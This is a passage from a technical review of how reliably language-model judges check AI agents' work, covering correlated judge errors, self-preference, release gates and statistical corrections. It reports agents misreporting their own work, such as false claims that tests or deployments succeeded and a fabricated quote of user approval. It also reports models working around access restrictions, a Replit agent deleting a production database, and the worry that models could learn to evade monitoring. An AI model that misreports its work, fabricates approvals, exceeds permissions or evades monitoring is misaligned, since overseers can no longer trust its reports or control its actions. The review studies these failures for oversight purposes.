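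Wrong labels may explain some of the 0.56 correlation. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and the judges make independent errors on 4% of pairs. Each judge will seem to be wrong on nearly 8% of pairs, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46, because judges that answer a mislabelled pair correctly are all marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on small models, which make so many real errors that the effect is hard to see. Wrong labels could also exaggerate the trends that Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found, since they cause a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors. They are a less likely explanation for the 0.60 correlation on a second set of pairs, about safety. The three strong judges were right on only 71% of those pairs, so about a quarter of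 the labels would have to be wrong to explain the result.

Language models' forecasting errors are even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so this is poor evidence about whether judges of finished work share mistakes.

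The best evidence from agents' work shows less similarity between judges' errors. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people label whether coding agents' transcripts and research agents' reports met specific requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 20.6% on the transcripts and 16.1% on the reports. Independent judges with similar error rates would overlap by about 7% and 4%, so the published figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.24 and 0.22.

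These low figures don't show that the three judges miss different false claims. On the coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, which mostly produces false alarms, and the other two tended to be too lenient, which mostly produces misses. A false alarm and a miss can't occur on the same case, so counting both kinds of error together lowers the overlap. The overlap in misses alone could be much higher.

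### A different kind of judge with the same errors

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. It compared three inexpensive language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The language-model judges cost 16 to 325 times as much to run as Jev. All four graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated. The material included no agent transcripts.

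The sample was Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with graded levels, 12 from each of seven sets. The three language models repeated Jev's answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). About 50% would have matched if their errors had been unrelated. For a second model of the same kind, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

The 96% figure overstates how alike the judges are in general. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its wrong answer 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six of the seven sets, and about 9 points more often on the seventh. Many of the confident errors may also not be real errors. Several people had rated the items in 72 of them, and in 62 of those cases the raters disagreed with each other.

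The overlap still limits how much accuracy improves when judges are combined. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev decides the cases it is confident about and a language model decides the rest. This saved money, but its accuracy never exceeded the best single judge's by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test answers.

### What a second judge adds

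Suppose two judges each miss 40% of false claims, and a system flags a claim if either judge flags it. If their misses are independent, both will miss 16% of false claims (0.4 × 0.4). If each judge misses a share m and their misses have a correlation of r, both will miss

m² + r × m(1 − m).

If two judges each miss 40% of false claims, and a claim is flagged when either judge flags it, adding the second judge reduces the share of missed claims from 40% to 16% when their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, the share falls only to 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%, which is half the reduction. In general, a correlation of r removes a share r of the benefit. Correlation between false alarms helps under this rule. If each judge flags 10% of true claims, the two together flag 19% when their errors are independent and 14.5% at a correlation of 0.5.

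Setia and colleagues published counts for their transcript judge and state judge that allow an estimate of the correlation between two judges' misses on harmful agent runs. On OS-Harm, the judges missed 20 and 22 of 61 harms. Both missed 14 (23%), compared with the 12% expected if their misses were independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.49. On the file and command-line tasks the correlation was about 0.2, but both judges missed only three harms there, so this estimate rests on little data.

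With three or more judges, the correlation between pairs is no longer enough to calculate how many claims they all miss. If three judges each miss 40% of claims and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 16% to 28%, and at 28% the third judge catches none of the claims that the other two both miss.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that models can all fail on the same problem much more often than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No vote among the models' answers can be right on such problems. But the finding rests on only 17 problems, and some of them may have faulty reference answers or grading. Chen had already corrected one grading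 program that misread wordy answers. The study also tested how well models solve problems, not how well they judge other models' work.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A common summary of a panel is its effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's.

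Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At this correlation, a panel of any size is worth less than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

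The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94% of the first set. But the judges' answers were scored against the majority opinion of 100 people, and the items deliberately included many on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't choose.

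The table compares the correlations. The figures for agents are estimates from published overlaps or counts.

| Material | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentences | 9 from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Pairs of responses | 10, using five small models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Pairs of responses | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
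| Coding agents' transcripts | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| Harmful agent runs (misses only) | One reading the transcript, one the final state | 0.49 | 1.3 |

A panel with a higher number of effective votes isn't necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five small ones, the panel had 3.8 effective votes and its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs. The panel of three strong judges from different companies had only 1.4 effective votes, but its majority was right on 93.3%.

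Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Peng and colleagues found that a majority of three to five verdicts from one judge was somewhat more accurate than a single verdict, and that further repeats added almost nothing. Repetition removes random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Judges that favour their own family

Several studies of agent transcripts have found that judges give higher marks to agents from their own model family. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded the same conversations between simulated users and agents on a seven-point scale. Claude gave higher marks than GPT did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

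*AgentLens* (2026) compared transcripts of coding work by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same two models as judges. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of comparisons each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the agent from the other family. Half of the bias towards a judge's own family came from one criterion, how pleasant the agent was to work with. On average, both judges preferred GPT-5.5. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which covers complaint handling, all four judges favoured their own family's agent, and GPT-5 did so least.

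In *GAUGE* and *AgentLens*, both judges evaluated the same transcripts, so differences in the quality of the agents' work can't explain the result. However, these comparisons don't show which judge was more accurate. A Claude judge may overrate Claude agents, or a GPT judge may underrate them.

Verma and colleagues could answer that question because a program had scored the same tool calls. As a judge, GPT-5.4 overrated its own lists of calls by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other four models, its error ranged from 0.024 too low to 0.034 too high. But it overrated the order of its own calls by 0.172, and no other model's by more than 0.008. These results cover only one judge, but together with the *AgentLens* result they suggest that a judge's preference for its own model family matters more for questions of taste than for questions of fact, such as whether a refund exists.

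### Whether apparent favouritism is really difficulty

Judges may also seem to favour their own answers because the question is hard. A judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the answers it is comparing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies of answers, summaries and other text. They took every comparison in which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative, regardless of which one the judge had preferred, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also wrong or worse than the alternative.

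On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap, so the judge's own authorship could not explain that share. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On reading-comprehension questions, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, and other models' wrong answers only 6.5 points less. Qwen2.5-7B slightly preferred the other models' wrong answers.

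The objection is strong against claims that models recognise and reward their own writing. It doesn't make the judges any safer to use, since a judge that can't recognise a wrong answer will still approve it. The test may also hide some real preference for mistakes that both models make. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong option, so the replacement will sometimes be the same as the answer it replaced, and any preference for that answer will cancel out.

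A smaller family effect appears even when quality is held constant. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge each other's responses. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measured which family wrote the best responses (correlation 0.95). This comparison made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi look unbiased.

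Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges rated the same family's responses. All four families received more support from their own judge than from other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points (7.6 for both Qwen and Yi). Controlling for human ratings of the responses didn't reduce the effect. Much of it was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, which suggests that familiar wording plays a part.

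Stronger models don't seem to be free of self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and found that more capable models were often no less biased. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which answers were equal, so their own preferences may have affected the result. *CAREBench* (2026), which uses strong models to grade single responses for risks to children, found no clear pattern by model family.

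### What disagreement reveals without reference answers

When one judge passes a claim and another flags it, exactly one of them is wrong, so the two judges' error rates add up to at least the share of claims on which they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of claims, at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. An operator who needs each judge to be wrong on less than 10% of claims can set an alarm for disagreement of 20% or more. The alarm goes off only when at least one judge has missed that target, and it requires no expensive checks.

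*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to verdicts with more than two options. Its method checks every possible answer key and raises an alarm if no key would let all the judges meet a required standard. The paper demonstrates this on 25 text comparisons graded by GPT-4 and by a benchmark's authors, with three possible verdicts: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It reports that no key would make both graders more than 50% accurate on every verdict. This conflicts with the published counts. If the benchmark authors' verdicts are the key, those authors are always right, and GPT-4 is right on 3 of 4 wins for A, 10 of 18 wins for B and all 3 ties.

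Even a correctly calculated alarm can't identify which judge is wrong, and it misses every mistake that the judges share. Setia and colleagues' two judges disagreed on 24 OS-Harm runs, which shows only that they made at least 24 errors between them. They actually made 62, because both were wrong on another 19 runs, which adds 38 errors. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 items but were right on only 90.9% of them.

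Some methods estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree. These methods usually assume that errors are independent, so they overestimate accuracy when judges share mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of claims, whether the claims are true or false. If their errors are independent, each pair agrees on 68% of claims, and the method correctly estimates their accuracy at 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, each pair agrees on 84%, and the same calculation gives an estimate of 91%.

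A low correlation between verdicts doesn't prove independence either. Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs of responses where judges that tend to favour one position had strongly supported the response marked as worse, so that nearly all of these pairs had a wrong majority. As they reversed more labels, the correlation between the votes in the test fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the number of votes the panel appeared to be worth rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority verdicts became less reliable. Finding mistakes like these requires expensive checks on claims where the judges agree as well as where they disagree.

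## Reports from deployed agents

In a deployed product, a judge's verdict has an effect only if the product stores it in a usable form and then blocks a release, alerts a person or sends the work back. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined these steps in an agent that takes food and drink orders. They attribute most of the failures they found to what happened after the judge had read the conversation.

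### A release gate that never read the judge's scores

The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions about the products and places an order once the customer confirms it. The product is in real use, but the test conversations come from a program that simulates customers of a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A judge passes or fails each conversation on three criteria: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It can also note a suspected bug. A fail on any criterion is logged, and recurring cases become tests. A separate release gate can block the product.

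Human review of the full conversations and tool calls found nine recurring problems in one batch, and Zhang and colleagues say the gate caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the review confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate caught.

These two results are hard to reconcile. The nine problems come from conversations 166 to 196 and the 23 defects from conversations 166 to 265, so the smaller batch appears to be part of the larger one. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in the larger batch, so it can't have caught anything in the first 31. The two catches probably came from the log of low scores, in which case the gate caught nothing in either batch.

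The gate could hardly have done better, because it did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a rule written into the code. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had not responded.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed none of them. Of the 125 notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with the step where the customer confirms the order. The rubric had no criterion for either, and the judge marked 113 of the 114 as failures of brand voice.

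In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer has to check the allergy against items the customer added earlier. That check has nothing to do with tone, but the judge logged this scenario under brand voice too. Across all the batches, half of the 30 recurring problems, such as losing track of the cart, fit no category in the rubric.

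### Noticing, recording and acting

A defect gets through such a system if the judge doesn't notice it, if the judge has nowhere suitable to record it, or if nothing acts on the record. Only the first is an error by the judge. With this gate, even a judge that made no mistakes would have produced 0 catches out of 23, so a stronger model would not have helped, though a small change to the gate's code could have helped a great deal. A false acceptance rate calculated from the gate's results would be 100%, but it would reflect the software around the judge rather than the judge's accuracy.

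To measure the judge itself, an operator has to save its raw output, including any free-text notes, and compare it with an expensive check. Zhang and colleagues saved the notes but didn't compare them with such a check. They sorted the notes by keyword and concluded that the judge often detected the defects, but nobody seems to have checked whether the 125 notes were right.

Many of the judge's 125 notes may have been false alarms. Two annotators independently labelled 80 of the simulated conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and at least one of them found a defect in 16 (20%). If that share also holds for the 220 conversations, about 44 were defective by this standard, and at least 81 of the notes were about conversations that neither annotator would have faulted. The annotators did overlook some real defects, and the 80 conversations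 may not be typical of the 220. But Mishra and colleagues' airline judge also raised many alarms about missing confirmations, and none of those was correct.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories to the rubric and allowing them to be grounds for failing a conversation. But if the gate had rejected every conversation with a bug note, it would have rejected 57% of the 220, and by the estimate above about two thirds of those rejections would have been wrong. They expect the new categories to fix the labels but to do little for defects that involve several turns. For those, they suggest showing the judge how the cart and the open order changed. They have tested neither change.

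The study covers one product and one brand, and the simulated customers place complicated orders more often than real ones would. The counts are also small, so two catches out of nine are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 55%. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. A later batch had more reviewers and a verifier "prompted to refute" their findings, which suggests that language models did some of the reviewing. These limits affect the percentages but not the finding that the gate flags nothing, since anyone can confirm the missing connection by reading the gate's code.

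### False reports in real coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding-agent sessions that developers had made public, some in code editors and some on the command line. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, it discarded records that the conversation didn't support, keeping 16,118 of 29,896. It then sorted the remaining records by type.

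GPT-5.4 labelled 22.6% of the episodes, or about 3,640, as inaccurate self-reporting, such as a claim that a test or deployment had succeeded when it had not. The 22.6% is a share of developers' complaints, not of agents' claims. It includes a false claim only if the developer noticed it and said so, so it omits the false claims that most need an expensive check.

Tang and colleagues published error rates for their judge. Two experts reviewed 200 of the final records and accepted 93% as genuine. On another 100 records, GPT-5.4's choice of complaint type matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time, while the two experts had initially matched each other 79% of the time. These figures cover all complaint types together. A random 100 records would include only about 23 cases of inaccurate self-reporting, too few to give a useful error rate for that type.

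They also report that inaccurate self-reporting makes up a growing share of complaints. Part of the increase may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, where the share was higher (27%) than in editors (20%). The share still rose within each type of session, but not by a statistically significant amount. Complaints of all types became less frequent per message, so a growing share doesn't necessarily mean more false reports.

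In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew sessions at random from one of the same two collections, rather than relying on complaints, and examined 435 of the agents' reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the record of the session up to that point, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). The sessions were ordinary work, unlike the deliberately demanding file reviews in OverclaimBench. "Unfaithful" here includes claims that go beyond the evidence, some of which may be true.

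Many of the false claims in a related set of sessions came with real evidence of success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the main repository instead of the branch in a contributor's copy that the pull request followed. Another pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the new version had not started and the healthy status belonged to the previous one. A judge that looked only for passing tests or a healthy status would have accepted both claims.

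Yang and colleagues also tested two ways of using GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, as a transcript judge. In the first, they asked the model only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. In the second, called FaithDetector, they told it which kinds of error to look for and had it compare each claim with the record. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts.

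| Judge | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 195 of 484 (40%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) |
| FaithDetector | 63 of 484 (13%) | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) |

These are the most useful error rates available for a recent model judging claims from real work. About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector passed were unfaithful, compared with about 10% of those passed using the simple question. Both methods used the same model, so the improvement came from the instructions and procedure. Some of it may reflect better recording of problems rather than better detection. The simple question allowed an answer in any form, and the scoring treated every claim that the answer didn't mention as passed, so the model may have detected problems that it didn't list.

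The annotators worked from the same kind of record as the judge, so the 13% is not a false acceptance rate against the actual state of the system. If a deployment failed without leaving a sign in the transcript, both the annotators and the judge would accept a claim that it had succeeded. In one report, the agent claimed that an installation command had created a particular file. The annotators accepted this as the command's normal effect, but FaithDetector flagged it because nothing in the record confirmed it. Listing the folder's contents would have shown whether the file existed.

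Missed claims also take time to correct. Yang and colleagues found that when a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded, dealing with it took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time.

### What developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI report how often their models misrepresent their own work, mostly in simulations and training. The table lists measurements from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

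| Measure | Material | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: false completion claims | About 4,100 simulated sessions per model | Claude Mythos 5 | Less frequent in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models |
| Anthropic: lying about its own work | Training episodes | An automated classifier | 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, 0.59% for Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI: misleading final reports on coding tasks | Tasks chosen to provoke them | Not stated | About four times as frequent in GPT-5.6 Sol as in GPT-6 Astra |
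| OpenAI: misaligned behaviour in coding | Simulations of more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff | Verdicts based on the model's private reasoning | About 53% fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Neither company gives an error rate for the judge alongside these results. Anthropic says its classifier is designed to flag only clear-cut cases, so most of its flags should be right, but nobody outside the company can tell how many false reports it misses. If it catches half of them, the true rate for Mythos 5.1 is about 0.36%, and if it catches a tenth, about 1.8%. Comparing models also requires the classifier to miss a similar share of each model's false reports. If a newer model's false reports were harder to recognise, the model would appear more honest than it was.

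The OpenAI simulation mostly concerns agents that exceed their authority, not false reports, but its result raises the same difficulty. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so fewer flags could mean better behaviour, less visible evidence or both. Astra also did better in tests of the models' actions. After meeting a warning or an access restriction, for instance, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably real, but the 53% figure may overstate or understate it.

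OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, information about internal incidents. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that a sharp fall in bad behaviour in future models could be a reason for more concern, because the models might have learned to evade the monitoring. It added that tests before release can't determine whether this has happened, which would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. The incidents came from OpenAI's own monitoring, so they don't include any that the monitoring missed.

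Anthropic also uses an automated system to monitor its staff's real use of its models, and reports that the system detected Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation of the user giving it. A program could have caught this by searching the user's messages for the quotation, which takes very little compute.

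### The rollback that worked

An agent can also be wrong when it admits failure. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted data from a customer's production database. It then told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback could not recover the data. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually. In a post quoted in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

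The two accounts describe the recovery differently, but both contradict the agent. A judge that was asked only whether the agent had completed its task would correctly have answered no, without testing the claim about the rollback. A transcript judge that was asked about that claim would have had little evidence besides the agent's explanation, unless it had information about how Replit's backups worked. Fortune reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, the answer could have led Lemkin to give up on data he could still recover.

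## Correcting many cheap verdicts with a few expensive checks

The judge in the 1,000-claim example flags 15% of claims, although only 10% are false. Running it on 100,000 claims would reduce the standard error of its flagged rate to about 0.1 percentage points, but the rate would still be five points too high.

A judge that agrees well with human reviewers can still get the overall rate wrong. If all 130 of the example judge's mistakes were false alarms, it would be right on 87% of claims but would flag 23% of them, when only 10% should be flagged. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a judge whose uncorrected scores would have led a researcher to publish a false finding, even though the judge was in "substantial agreement" with human raters. Audits can correct the rate, but how much the judge's verdicts add to the audits depends on the method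 and the judge.

### Working backwards from the error rates

Let θ be the share of claims that are false. The judge flags false claims at a rate equal to its sensitivity and true claims at a rate of one minus its specificity, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.15. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

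θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the example's numbers, this is (0.15 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05/0.5, or 10%.

The same relationship converts a limit on false claims into a limit on the flagged rate. If an operator will release an agent only when fewer than 5% of its claims are false, the flagged rate must be below 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 12.5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds a statistical test on this conversion, using error rates estimated from a small labelled set.

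The denominator measures how much more often the judge flags false claims than true ones. A judge that flags nothing, like the ordering agent's release gate in its batch of 100, has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. The formula then gives 0/0, because verdicts that never vary contain no information about θ.

The formula's estimate is very unstable when the judge barely beats chance. Advani's best judge flagged 13% of false successes and about 8% of true ones. The difference between those rates, about 0.05, is the formula's denominator, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by about 20 points. Even with the example judge, the formula would return an impossible −4% if the judge happened to flag only 8% of a batch.

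The judge's error rates are also uncertain, because they come from audits. Among 200 random audits, about 20 claims will be false, and a sensitivity measured on 20 cases has a standard error of 11 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the uncertainties as follows, where p is the flagged rate among n judged claims, and the audits contain m₁ false claims and m₀ true ones:

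variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

With 1,000 judged claims and 200 separate audits, the three terms are 0.00013, 0.00012 and 0.00041. Dividing their sum by 0.25 gives 0.0026, whose square root is a standard error of 5.1 percentage points. Estimating the rate of false claims from the 200 audits alone would give a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.1 points. The correction does much worse because it uses the audits only to measure the judge's accuracy and leaves out how many of the audited claims were false.

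### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average over many claims and subtracts its average error on the audited ones. In the example, about 20 of the 200 audited claims are false, but the judge flags about 30. It overcounts by about five percentage points, so subtracting five from its overall rate of 15% gives an estimate of 10%.

Both averages are uncertain. The flagged rate on 1,000 separate claims has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85/1,000, or 0.00013. On a single audited claim, the judge's error is +1 for a false alarm (9% of claims), −1 for a miss (4%) and 0 otherwise. This error has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.13 − 0.05², or 0.1275, so its average over 200 audits has a variance of 0.1275/200, or 0.00064. The two variances add up to about 0.00077, which gives the corrected rate a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

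That is worse than the 2.1 points from the audits alone, so adding the 1,000 verdicts made the estimate less precise. Even unlimited verdicts would only bring the standard error down to 2.5 points, because the judge's error varies more from claim to claim (a variance of 0.1275) than the truth does (0.09). According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), PPI can be less efficient than using the labels alone whenever the variance of the verdicts is more than twice their covariance with the truth. Here the covariance is 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.045, and twice that is 0.09, which is less than the verdicts' variance of 0.1275.

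The remedy in *PPI++* (2023) is to give the judge less weight:

estimate = share of audits that are false + λ × (flagged rate among judged claims − flagged rate among audits).

When λ is 0, the judge has no effect on the estimate, and when λ is 1, the method is ordinary PPI. If the judge flags 15% of claims overall but only 12% of the audited ones, the audit sample probably contains slightly too few false claims, so the formula raises the estimate by λ times three percentage points.

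Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the best weight in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. For m audits and n separate judged claims, it is the covariance divided by the product of (1 + m/n) and the variance of the verdicts. In the example, this is 0.045/(1.2 × 0.1275), or 0.29. The variance of the estimate is then 0.00045 − 0.045²/(0.1275 × 200 × 1.2), or 0.00038, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points.

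| Method | Standard error (points) | Random audits that would be equally precise |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.1 | 34 |
| PPI | 2.8 | 118 |
| The 200 audits alone | 2.1 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 2.0 | 234 |

With the best method, 1,000 verdicts from this judge save 34 audits.

In practice the operator has to estimate λ from the same audits, and the estimate is unreliable when there are few of them. If 10% of claims are false, 30 random audits have a 4% chance of containing no false claims, in which case the operator can't tell from them whether the judge is useful. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. With small sets, it also pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value.

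Rogan–Gladen's one advantage, and the reason Lee and colleagues prefer it, is that it still works when the audits come from a batch with a different share of false claims. Suppose 30% of the claims in an older, audited batch were false and the judge flagged 25% of the batch, five points too few. If the judge flags 15% of a new batch, PPI adds those five points and estimates that 20% are false, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 10%. Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both batches, which may not be true if the agent has changed.

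### How many audits a judge can save

With unlimited judged claims, PPI++ makes each audit worth 1/(1 − ρ²) audits, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For a judge that only passes or flags claims,

ρ² = θ(1 − θ) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [p(1 − p)].

In the example, ρ² is 0.09 × 0.25/0.1275, or 0.18, so combining the judge's verdicts with 200 audits can give an estimate at most as precise as 243 audits alone would. Arawjo considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use and recommends at least 0.4, at which 200 audits with the judge can match up to 333 without it.

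The published error rates from earlier sections are enough to make the same calculation for real judges.

| Judge | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | ρ² | Most that 200 audits can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advani's best judge, tau2-bench | 13% | 8% | 0.01 | 201 |
| The example judge | 60% | 10% | 0.18 | 243 |
| Universal Verifier, Browserbase transcripts | 92% | 31% | 0.34 | 304 |
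| GPT-6 Astra with a simple question, coding reports | 60% | 4% | 0.38 | 324 |
| GPT-6 Astra with FaithDetector, coding reports | 87% | 2% | 0.74 | 776 |

With the same model, FaithDetector's procedure increases the possible saving from 124 audits to 576, but both numbers would probably be smaller if measured against the state of the system.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model it evaluates succeeds, it can at most halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it produces. The proof also assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, that each output is either right or wrong, that the judge either accepts or rejects it, that the labelled cases are a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5,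 which is why the saving cannot exceed half.

For agents' claims, the limit applies to a judge when at least half of its flags are wrong. The agent's success rate is the share of its claims that are true, which is also the accuracy of a judge that passes everything. Compared with that judge, each correct flag removes a mistake and each false alarm adds one, so a judge whose flags are wrong at least half the time is no more accurate. The limit applies to the example judge because 90 of its 150 flags are false alarms.

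The most useful judge that still falls under the limit would catch all 100 false claims and also flag 100 true ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, which makes each audit worth 1.8 audits done without the judge. As false claims become rarer, the best possible value approaches 2.

The limit is looser for better judges. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the cap on each audit's value is four. FaithDetector was right on 95.5% of claims when 79.5% were faithful, so a value of 3.9 per audit does not contradict the proof. Checking a claim can be much easier than doing the work, especially for a judge that can query the system. But the judge has to keep improving as agents do. If only 2% of claims were false, a judge would need to be right on more than 98% for the limit to loosen, and the value of each audit with the example judge would be only 1.05.

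Dorner and colleagues also measured how much labeling a judge could save on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, using models from 2024. Combined with the judge's verdicts, each label was worth less than two labels alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings in every case. This raised the value of a label slightly above two when the model being judged was Llama 3 70B, but not when it was closer to the judge's own level.

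### Savings in practice

Lyu and Thompson's October 2026 study of occupational tasks, *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found almost no saving. Workers had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant acceptable without edits. The study compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 of these ratings. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B.

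Lyu and Thompson combined raw judge scores with a limited number of worker ratings, using a tuned weight. The standard deviation of the resulting estimates was 0.96 to 1.02 times that of estimates from the ratings alone. A much larger improvement was impossible because even calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. With scores that weak, 200 ratings plus the judge can give an estimate only as precise as 219 ratings would alone, at most. Only one worker rated each response, so some of the unexplained variation is presumably disagreement among workers, which no judge could predict. Audits of whether a refund exists should involve much less disagreement.

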